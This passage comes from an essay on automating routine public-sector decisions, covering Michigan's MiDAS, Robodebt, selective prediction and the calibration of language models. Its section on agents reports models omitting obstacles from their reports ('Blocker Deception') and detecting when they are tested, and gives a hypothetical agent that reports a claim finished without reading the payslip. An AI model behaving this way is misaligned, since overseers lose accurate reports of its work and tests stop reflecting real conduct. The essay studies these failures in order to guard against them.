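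The dispute behind it concerns a tool that sets support packages for older people. A human assessor examines the person and enters the results, and the tool calculates the package. When Chaney wrote the policy paper, neither assessors nor reviewers could change the outcome. A reviewer could only assess the person again and re-enter the information, and a review could take up to 90 days. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that after complaints and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed changes to "clearly incorrect" results, and that Chaney told parliament this was too narrow. In the same speech, she accepted that automation can handle routine, rules-based decisions faster and more consistently than people.

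Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, made a similar argument about a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. They objected that the bill would allow automated decisions with few safeguards, and said it should spell out which kinds are safe to automate. The government has since given its Attorney-General the job of regulating automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations under the Privacy Act must begin disclosing their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, as the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains. Disclosure may help people challenge a decision, but it doesn't restrict what an organisation may automate.

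### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit and then replaced most of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule required an organisation to qualify for an exception before fully automating a significant decision. The new rule generally allows full automation if the organisation tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity.

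techUK's *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* puts the industry's case. techUK, a trade association, welcomed the bill as a risk-based approach that would free organisations to automate low-risk uses while keeping safeguards for the rest. This is the harm-based view in outline, and it is reasonable as far as it goes. But techUK's examples of low-risk uses include initial checks of eligibility for credit, and the EU court had treated a credit score as significant enough to fall under Article 22. Once low risk is the test, a great deal depends on who gets to say what counts as low. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament that automation can't supply discretion or professional judgment, and that it can produce wrong decisions at speed and at scale.

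The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether temporary staff were meaningfully involved in HMRC's first rollout. The new safeguards also apply mostly after the decision. They may be enough for someone who can wait for a correction, but a person with no savings may miss a rent payment before it arrives.

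### Questions of fact

No audit can settle whether the state owes people a human answer. But supporters of all three views also rely on beliefs about what happens in real caseloads, and evidence can test these:

- How many hard cases does routine work contain, and can a system recognise them?
- Do the cases, or the right answers, change after an organisation has tested the system?
- How many people does a small error rate affect at full volume, and do the errors share a cause?
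- How quickly do people discover a wrong decision, and how completely can anyone undo it?
- Does a person who reviews each case catch the machine's errors? If not, a requirement for human review adds delay and little protection.
- Do staff keep the skill to decide cases themselves after a machine has taken over most of them?

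## Hard cases inside routine work: income averaging in Michigan and Australia

In the 2010s, benefits agencies in Michigan and Australia looked for people who had collected benefits while they were earning. Each agency automated the routine office task of comparing the income people had reported with the wages their employers had reported. The employers' figures often covered a quarter or a whole year, while the benefit depended on income in a single week or fortnight. Both systems estimated that income by spreading the wages evenly over the longer period.

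Both systems followed fixed rules and were not AI in today's sense. Their work was routine by the strictest definition, the one Autor and colleagues used, so they are a fair test of how many hard cases routine work can contain.

### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While out of work, she claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight and correctly reports that she has no income. The first $100 of income in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

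The tax office knows only that she earned $26,000 in the year. Dividing by 26 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the ones in which she earned nothing. On that income, her benefit should have been lower by

0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this comes to $5,850. The system bills her for that amount, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income by $1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but this doesn't help her because she claimed no benefit in those fortnights.

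Averaging gives the right answer for many other people, including anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total when earnings vary somewhat. For example, someone who stays on the benefit all year and earns $400 and $600 in alternate fortnights should have their benefit reduced by $150 and then $250. Averaging reduces it by $200 each time, so the total is correct as long as the office sets the underpayments against the overpayments. An office that tested the method on people like this could conclude that it worked perfectly. The large errors occur when someone moves between work and benefits partway through the period, and unemployment benefits are meant for people in that situation.

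### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Bridge Magazine reports that the system cost $47 million and that the agency had laid off 400 people, a third of its workforce, a year earlier.

A federal court described the process in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. When two records disagreed, MiDAS flagged the case and generated a questionnaire for the claimant. It then decided the case with logic trees (fixed chains of questions), produced a notice of fraud, and began to collect the money. Staff could take over one or more of these stages, except generating the questionnaire, but in many cases nobody did.

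According to Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015), the agency presumed fraud if a person didn't return the questionnaire, and some people missed it because it went to an online account. MiDAS looked back as far as six years, so many of them had long since returned to work and had no reason to check that account.

The penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Kruth (2015) explains in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* that claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds without going to court. David Vela, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him only when the agency began taking a quarter of his pay each week. It had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier.

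Kevin Grifka, another electrician, lost his job in February 2014. His lawsuit said that he had earned $9,407 that quarter before the layoff and nothing afterwards. The system spread this over all 13 weeks, at about $724 a week, so he appeared to have been working while he collected benefits. The agency demanded nearly $13,000 and took his federal tax refund of about $8,500 before it dropped the claim and returned the money. An IT specialist whom Metro Times calls Sue started a job on 14 February, and the system spread her wages back to 1 January. She faced a bill of more than $11,000 until a judge dismissed it.

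Michigan had 7,164 fraud cases in 2013 and 23,385 in 2014, according to Bridge Magazine. The agency eventually had to check whether the new system was really catching more cheats, as a manager could have inferred from the increase.

In 2016, the agency reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and withdrew 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That figure became widely known as the error rate of MiDAS, but it covers only the first batch. The agency then expected to review about 50,000 cases, involving some 40,000 people. By the end it had reviewed 62,784, not counting 4,955 that people had already settled by appealing, and the number of people had risen to 49,910. The table combines the first review with an interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment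 Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the final totals in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
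| Computer, then staff, final total | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. If the 40,195 computer-only cases include the first batch, the agency reversed roughly 74% of the rest, well below the well-known 93%.

The figures don't establish that human involvement halved the error rate, from 85% to 44%, because the two groups of cases differed from the start. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that the second group involved contact with the claimant as well as some work by staff. People who can be reached may differ from people who have moved house, and the cases that the system referred to an investigator may have been more suspicious to begin with. To measure what staff added, the agency would have had to assign cases to the two groups at random.

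A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to commit fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons it had given three months earlier for the group with staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers didn't, so nobody could say whether those claimants had been overpaid. The reversals show how many accusations the agency couldn't support, rather than how many people were innocent, but that is still a dreadful result for a system that imposed a fourfold penalty.

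The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. An agreement that ended a federal lawsuit requires it to obtain wage records that tie earnings to a particular week, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). After its review, the agency set out to refund $20.8 million.

Compensation for the wider damage took much longer. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* reports that in 2019 the state's supreme court limited the main class action to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court held that they could seek damages. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that about 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement, which a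 court approved in January 2024. By then some had lost homes or gone bankrupt, harms that a late refund doesn't reverse.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme was much larger. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated it and reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview, which describes how the Department of Human Services (DHS) handled the same task before the scheme.

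DHS had matched its records against the tax office's for years. A mismatch used to start an inquiry. Each year, DHS picked about 20,000 files that had the largest discrepancies and seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person to check for a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. DHS might raise a debt only after these steps.

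Robodebt removed most of the officer's work. The system sent the person a letter with the employer's figure and asked them to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce acceptable evidence, the system averaged the employer's figure over the employment period the employer had given, often the entire year. It then calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. Recipients now had to disprove debts that DHS would previously have had to verify.

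This was a lot to ask. The letters concerned income from up to five years earlier, while the DHS website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. DHS wrote to whatever address it had on file, and it left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

Replying could be as risky as not replying. Some people logged in and confirmed their income for the year because the total was correct. Nobody had warned them that the system would then divide that total evenly across the year and use the result to calculate a debt.

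DHS could have foreseen much of this. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact, which implied that the automated system would average the income of most of the others. DHS went ahead without properly evaluating the pilots. In September 2016 it moved from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, contacting as many people each week as its officers had reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

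Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case, worked full-time for the first half of a tax year, then stopped to study and received a student benefit only in the second half. The system spread her wages over the whole year, much as in the example of the woman who lost her job. Amato told the commission that the mistake was "really obvious".

The method was also unlawful. The Social Security Act bases the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that someone with no income that fortnight gets help. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change.

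The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the Cabinet submission. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated.

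Meanwhile, members of the administrative tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside some debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. DHS corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The rulings therefore didn't change how other people's debts were handled, whereas a spam filter uses corrections from its users to sort later mail.

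The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Its Solicitor-General had advised in September that such debts had no legal basis without further evidence, and the Federal Court then declared the same in Amato's case. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people.

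Some of these people really had been overpaid, but the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including theirs. No one knows how many people were overpaid, because finding out would have required the payslips that the scheme operated without.

A first class action led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the lawyers appealed that settlement and won a further A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the law firm expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start on individually assessed claims in mid-2028. About 125,000 people registered, and the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*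 (2026). When the scheme began, the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included it.

### Why the system flagged so many unusual cases

Averaging is correct for most employees with permanent jobs, because they earn much the same every payday. If they report their income correctly, it matches the average. People with uneven incomes can produce a mismatch even when they report correctly. They may be a small group overall, but they will be overrepresented in the cases an office finds by looking for mismatches.

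A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Take 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 have uneven incomes, and suppose that 1% of people in both groups report their income wrongly. The system flags all 5,000 people with uneven incomes, whether they reported correctly or not. Among the other 95,000, it flags only the 950 who misreported. People with uneven incomes are 5% of the population but 84% of the flagged cases. In general, if q is the share of people with uneven incomes and m is the share of people who misreport, the share of flagged cases with uneven incomes is

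q / (q + (1 − q) × m)

Averaging is right for 95% of this population, so an office that tested it on a random sample would probably find it accurate. But 4,950 of the 5,950 people it flags have done nothing wrong. The rarer misreporting is among people with steady incomes, the larger the share of flagged people who are unusual cases.

The agencies started with people whose incomes were more uneven than most. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the royal commission and summarised the results in The Conversation. Among people who had earnings in a year when they received a benefit, the share with a stable income throughout was under 3% for youth payments, around 5% for the main unemployment benefit and for Austudy, a student payment, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had fortnights when their income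 differed from their own average by more than A$200.

People also moved on and off benefits frequently. About 783,000 people were receiving the main unemployment benefit at the start of the 2015–16 financial year. Around 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left. Australian governments had encouraged some of this irregularity by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients to take part-time and casual work. Recipients who took such work were more likely to receive a Robodebt letter.

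Two further steps in the Australian process made the mix worse. DHS officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files for each year, and the royal commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money really owed. Robodebt then went back to the same years for the remaining discrepancies, when many of the strongest cases were already gone. After that, it averaged the incomes of people who didn't reply to its letter. Someone who had found steady work and moved to another city was more likely to miss the letter than someone still on benefits at the same address.

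So the hard cases were not rare in the work the systems did, even if they were rare among workers in general. A random audit would have revealed this only if it had sampled the cases the systems were going to act on, but the sample could have been small. If half of all the debts had been wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 20 would have been about one in a million. But the auditors would have needed the payslips, because a truthful casual worker and a person who had hidden a steady job could look identical in the matched records.

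### Were these simply bad rules?

A good objection to using these cases against routine automation is that averaging was a bad rule, and in Australia an unlawful one. A clerk with a calculator would have reached the same wrong answer, so perhaps the lesson is just that an office should check its rules before automating them.

Much of the evidence supports this objection. In DHS's manual version of its scheme in 2015, staff still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. In Michigan, the agency reported in May 2017 that it had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with staff involvement, and averaging accounted for 72% of them. Those nearly 5,000 wrong or unsupported findings made up about a third of the cases with staff involvement that it had reviewed. Grifka argued in the lawsuit that "any human being" who looked at the file would easily have seen the error. This seems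 too hopeful, although nobody recorded how closely staff had looked at those 5,000 cases. A reviewer who applies the same bad rule as the machine won't correct the error.

The objection is even stronger for Michigan's findings of fraud, because fraud requires intent to deceive. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights* (2015) told the states that staff must decide whether a claimant committed fraud, since the decision involves judging credibility and intent. A supporter of automating routine tasks first could fairly say that MiDAS was doing work that was never routine. And no rule about which tasks to automate would have stopped officials who were prepared to mislead their colleagues about the law.

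Even so, the objection doesn't make routineness a reliable signal of safety. Dividing a total by 13 or 26 is routine office work, even when it gives the wrong answer. A manager who asked only whether the steps were repetitive and could be written down would have approved both systems. The manager could also require the rule to be correct for every case it will be applied to, but the judgment of safety would then depend on that requirement, and the repetitiveness of the task doesn't show whether it is met.

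DHS officers in Australia had used averaging for years before Robodebt without causing a scandal. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, quotes the royal commission's finding that they did so "relatively seldom". They usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable. The officers were using judgement to decide when an average was good enough, which was easy to overlook because it left little trace in the procedure. DHS automated the arithmetic but dropped the decision about when to use it. Anyone who had watched the old process would have seen averaging go smoothly because the hard cases had already been removed.

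The scale of the harm also depends on how the rule is applied. An officer who misused averaging could harm only the people whose files they handled, and some of those people could have explained the mistake by telephone. Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week and applied the rule to everyone who didn't respond in time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) treated this partly as a problem of automation. Among other things, it recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions.

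The U.S. Department of Labor's later guidance, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights*, sets a more careful rule. A state may not establish an overpayment from quarterly wages alone, because it doesn't know what the person earned each week. If it has asked both the employer and the claimant for weekly figures and received none, it may still average wages over a pay period of up to one month. It must account for the job's start date, if known, and give the claimant a chance to rebut the result. It may also calculate a weekly figure from an annual salary if it knows when the person started and whether they worked full-time.

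The department even allows a state to have a computer issue an overpayment decision without staff if there is no question of fraud, the claimant has had proper notice and hasn't replied, and the employer or someone else has supplied enough information to establish the overpayment for each week. This rule is quite permissive, given that MiDAS had just failed. The test is whether the agency has enough evidence about the particular person. A computer may therefore be allowed to decide one case alone but not another that goes through identical steps, because one employer sent weekly payslips and the other sent a quarterly total.

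The Michigan and Australian cases can't show how often routine automation goes wrong. People know about these systems because they failed, and many agencies have presumably automated similar comparisons without trouble. The cases also can't show that a modern AI system would repeat the mistake. A language model that read Sue's file might well have picked up a start date of 14 February, if her employer had supplied one. But Grifka's proof was in the pay stubs and layoff notice that he kept himself. A system working only from the agency's records could have treated him correctly only by detecting that those records weren't enough to decide his case.

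## Whether a system can recognise the cases it should pass on

Those who favour automating routine tasks first would handle cases like Grifka's by letting the system decide the ordinary claims and escalate the odd ones to a person, much as a mail-sorting machine sends an operator the addresses it can't read. This works if the system can pick out the odd claims before it acts on them. An office can measure how often it does.

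### Setting a threshold

Computer scientists call this arrangement selective prediction. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic idea in 1957 for machines that read printed characters:

1. For each case, the system produces a decision and a confidence score, a number that is meant to be higher when the decision is more likely to be right.
2. The office chooses a threshold for the score.
3. The system carries out the decision if the score reaches the threshold, and escalates the case if it doesn't.

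Coverage is the share of all cases that the system decides. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it decides. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, but it reduces selective risk only if wrong decisions tend to get lower scores than right ones. Otherwise, the system passes a random selection of cases to people.

Software that sorts claims into categories usually calculates a probability for each category, which can serve as the score. With a language model, a developer can ask for a percentage along with the answer, or run the model several times on the same case and count how often the answers agree. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the model makes the same mistake every time.

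The right threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose that reviewing a case costs c, that a wrong decision does harm worth h, and that reviewers always get the case right. If p is the chance that the system's decision is right, it should act alone only when

(1 − p) × h < c

If a review costs £10 and a mistake costs £20, the system is justified in acting without review when it is more than 50% confident. If the mistake costs a family £2,000, it needs to be more than 99.5% confident. An office that adds escalation to a routine task therefore still has to estimate how much harm an error would do.

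### An example with 10,000 claims

Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims, of which 9,700 are ordinary and 300 are unusual. The system gets 0.2% of the ordinary claims wrong and 40% of the unusual ones. If it decides everything, it makes

9,700 × 0.002 + 300 × 0.4 = 19.4 + 120 ≈ 139 errors

It is right 98.6% of the time, but 3% of the claims produce 86% of its errors.

Now suppose the system escalates 3% of the ordinary claims and 80% of the unusual ones. It still decides 9,409 ordinary claims and 60 unusual ones, so it makes

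9,409 × 0.002 + 60 × 0.4 = 18.8 + 24 ≈ 43 errors

If the system catches only 20% of the unusual claims, it decides the other 240 itself and gets 96 of them wrong, for a total of about 115 errors.

| What the system escalates | Claims escalated | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 139 | 1.39% |
| A random 531 claims | 531 | 94.7% | 132 | 1.39% |
| 3% of ordinary, 80% of unusual | 531 | 94.7% | 43 | 0.45% |
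| 3% of ordinary, 20% of unusual | 351 | 96.5% | 115 | 1.19% |

A manager could easily think the system that catches 20% is the better one, because it has higher coverage and sends staff less work. Reviewing the escalated claims won't reveal the mistake, because the unusual claims the system missed were never escalated. The office has to audit claims that the system decided, and it needs to check more than a few hundred. A random sample of 300 would contain, on average, one or two errors from the better system and three or four from the worse one, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. With 3,000 claims, the averages are about 14 and 36.

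These figures assume that error rates within each group don't change, so the system still gets 40% of the remaining unusual claims wrong. A good score would leave fewer errors, because it would also escalate the claims within each group that the system is most likely to get wrong. A bad one could escalate unusual claims that the system would have decided correctly and keep the ones it gets wrong. In the example with 80% caught, the 60 remaining unusual claims could contain anywhere from 0 to 60 errors, so the total could be anywhere from 19 to 79. The totals also leave out any mistakes people make on the escalated claims.

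### What conformal methods guarantee

A score of 0.9 might mean that one system is right nine times in ten and another only six. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, can turn almost any score into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often the list will contain the right one.

Suppose an office has 999 past claims with known answers that it didn't use to build the system. For each claim, it measures how badly the right answer fitted the system's prediction, for instance as one minus the probability the system assigned to that answer. It sorts the 999 results from best fit to worst and takes the 950th as a cutoff. For a new claim, the system lists every answer that fits at least as well as the cutoff. The list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, because the new claim is equally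 likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and 950 of those are within the cutoff. The system can then act when the list has exactly one answer and escalate when it has both "pay" and "refuse".

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will produce more lists with both answers. But it depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the past claims and the new one are like draws from the same pool, so any order of them is equally likely.

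An office can break this assumption without noticing. For example, once HMRC had moved the payroll check to the end of its Child Benefit enquiries, a cutoff based on the pilot's cases would have been less reliable than it appeared. Cases can also change over time, so a cutoff that was sound when the office tested it can become unreliable.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all claims. For 10,000 claims, a 95% guarantee allows 500 failures, so the list could miss the right answer for every one of the 300 unusual claims. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the claims that the system decides alone. Suppose the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", and half the lists contain both while the rest contain one. A list with both always contains the right answer, so all the failures come from the claims with one-answer lists, which the system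 decides alone. The error rate among those claims could be as high as 10%. Related methods can limit that error rate directly, but they need a similar assumption about past and future cases.

An office can also calculate a separate cutoff for each group of claims if it knows which groups to separate. HMRC knew which claimants lived in Northern Ireland, but to give them their own cutoff, somebody would first have had to think of the land border.

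The "right answers" in the past claims are also only as accurate as the office's records. If Michigan's agency had used old decisions based on averaged wages, a conformal method would have guaranteed that the system usually agreed with the averaging.

### What models do when information is missing

A claim without its payslips lacks the facts needed to decide it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle questions with the same problem. In one example, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains why it matters.

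The test has answerable questions for comparison and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on recent events. Others are ordinary maths and science problems from which the researchers deleted everything before the final question. The researchers measured how often a model abstained when it should have, either by declining to give a definite answer or by pointing out what was missing. This is much the same measure as the 80% and 20% in the example with 10,000 claims.

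Models recognised nearly all the questions with no known answers in one set, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in a medical set. They rarely abstained without good reason, so their main error was answering when they should have abstained. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two models with this training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy but further reduced abstention. An office that picks the model with the best test scores therefore may not get the one that is best at escalating.

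The models were from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o1. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are out of date. Another language model graded the responses, and it agreed with human labels on only 88% of a sample. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

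*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable, even when their answers don't show it. If that holds for office work, developers may be able to get a better escalation signal from inside a model than from its written answer.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of hallucination on how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting uncertainty. Developers who select and train models for high scores on such tests will get models that guess.

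*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure from training on human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training can increase confidence without increasing accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to change the scoring of the existing tests that developers compete on, because an extra test for hallucination would leave the old incentive in place. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs three, and "I don't know" still scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

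p − 3 × (1 − p)

points on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model that does well on this test has to identify the questions where it falls short of 75%.

Offices can create the same incentive themselves. If a manager judges an AI system by how many claims it closes without help, whoever adjusts the system will be tempted to lower the threshold. The system will close more claims immediately, but the extra errors may take months to appear as appeals, if they ever do.

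### Whether stated confidence is any use

Another test is to ask a model, before it attempts a task, how likely it is to succeed, and then compare its estimate with the result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this with 1,140 Python coding tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. On average, every model overestimated its chance of success. Newer Claude models seemed to overestimate less, while the other two families showed no trend.

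The gap can be much larger for agents. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their success after they finished the work. Agents using Google's Gemini predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time.

A confidence score can be badly inflated and still rank cases usefully. Suppose a system reports 99% confidence on simple claims and is right 98% of the time, but reports 95% on difficult ones and is right only 60% of the time. The 95% figure is far too high, but a threshold of 97% would still separate the two groups. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found roughly this pattern in the three methods it compared, which all produced inflated confidence scores that were still useful for ranking.

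An office has to recalibrate such scores before using them as probabilities. If it checks 200 past claims with a reported confidence of 90% and finds 140 correct, it can treat a 90% score from that system as a 70% chance of being correct. The same checks will show whether the ranking is good enough. Most models in the coding study did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but a system can do better than chance and still miss most errors. In the earlier example, a system that escalated 20% of unusual claims and 3% of ordinary ones left 115 of the 139 errors.

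How people ask for the estimate also affects its accuracy. *Uncertainty Decomposition* suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asking agents to look for bugs in the finished work, rather than whether it succeeded, tended to give the most accurate estimates. An office could have a second AI system look for reasons why a proposed refusal is wrong. This would cost little and is probably worth doing, but in the study, looking for bugs reduced overconfidence without eliminating it.

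The most encouraging result is from *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trained agents to make their confidence match the outcome of the whole task. Agents already attempted each task several times during training, which supplied the successes and failures needed for this. Even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early sign of whether it would succeed, and this held across different environments and training methods. Overconfidence therefore seems to be at least partly a product of training, and developers can reduce it.

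This method would be harder to use in a benefits office. A test environment can show immediately whether a task succeeded, but an office may learn of a wrong refusal only if the person appeals. If the office counted every decision without an appeal as a success, the system would learn to predict who appeals. It could then be most confident in its decisions about people who didn't appeal because they never received the refusal letter.

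### Obstacles that agents leave out

Escalation also fails when an agent meets an obstacle and doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this in a section called "Blocker Deception".

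In a claims office, an agent might fail to open an attached payslip, decide the claim from the employer's quarterly total, and report that it had finished. The reviewer would see a normal decision, with nothing to show that the agent hadn't read the payslip.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. An office that uses the same models through other software may have to write and test its own instructions. It also doesn't have to rely on the agent's report for facts that ordinary software can check. For example, the program that runs the agent can record whether the payslip opened and escalate the claim if it didn't.

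OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could detect when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects such evaluations to become more misleading. If a model reports problems more carefully during a test than at work, the test cases and the real ones are not exchangeable, and a threshold based on the test will let too many errors through. Auditing real decisions is a better check if nothing in a case reveals whether someone will audit it.

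### Hard cases that look ordinary

A score can separate cases only if they differ in something the system has access to. Escalation can make routine work safe enough to automate when unusual cases look unusual, as an unreadable address does, and an audit finds that the few missed cases do little harm.

In Michigan, the difficult cases often involved a job that had started or ended partway through a quarter, which a new claim for unemployment benefit strongly suggests. A simple rule to escalate those cases could have protected Grifka, but it might have covered so many of the flagged cases that the computer had little left to decide.

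Something similar would have happened with the Child Benefit matches. Since 61% of the people in the closed enquiries were eligible, a well-calibrated score based only on the match would have put the chance that a suspension was right at 39% at most, which is too low for any sensible threshold to let the system act. Good calibration would have protected the claimants by showing that the decision, though routine, wasn't fit to run unsupervised.

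A confidence threshold offers much less protection when a few hard cases look the same as many ordinary ones. Suppose 10,000 claims have identical records, and the usual decision is wrong for 60 of them. The best possible system would give every claim a perfectly calibrated confidence score of 99.4%. With a threshold at or below 99.4%, the system decides all 10,000 claims and gets 60 wrong. With a higher threshold, it escalates every claim. A more capable model can't do better with the same records, because they don't contain the fact that distinguishes the 60.

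An office that can't accept those 60 errors needs information from outside the records, and usually the only way to get it is to ask people before acting. That takes time, and some people won't reply, so the office also has to decide how to handle their cases. In Robodebt, DHS used income averaging when people didn't reply.

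## Whether routine work stays the same once automated

A clean audit or a well-chosen threshold is useful only while new cases resemble the old ones. The work can change while the forms, the screens and the number of cases stay the same, yet staff who have seen the same sort of claim a thousand times expect to see it again.

### A different mix, or a different right answer

Distribution shift is a change, after an office has built or tested a system, in the cases it receives or in the right answers to them. A formula in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts how students will perform, separates these possibilities:

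P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

In a claims office, X is what the record contains and Y is the right decision. P(X) is how often each kind of record appears. P(Y | X) is the chance that a particular decision is right for a claim with that record.

If P(X) changes, the office gets a different mix of cases, which researchers call covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, 3% were unusual and the system made 139 errors. If the unusual share rises to 6%, it makes

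9,400 × 0.002 + 600 × 0.4 ≈ 259

errors, although it still gets 0.2% of the ordinary claims and 40% of the unusual ones wrong.

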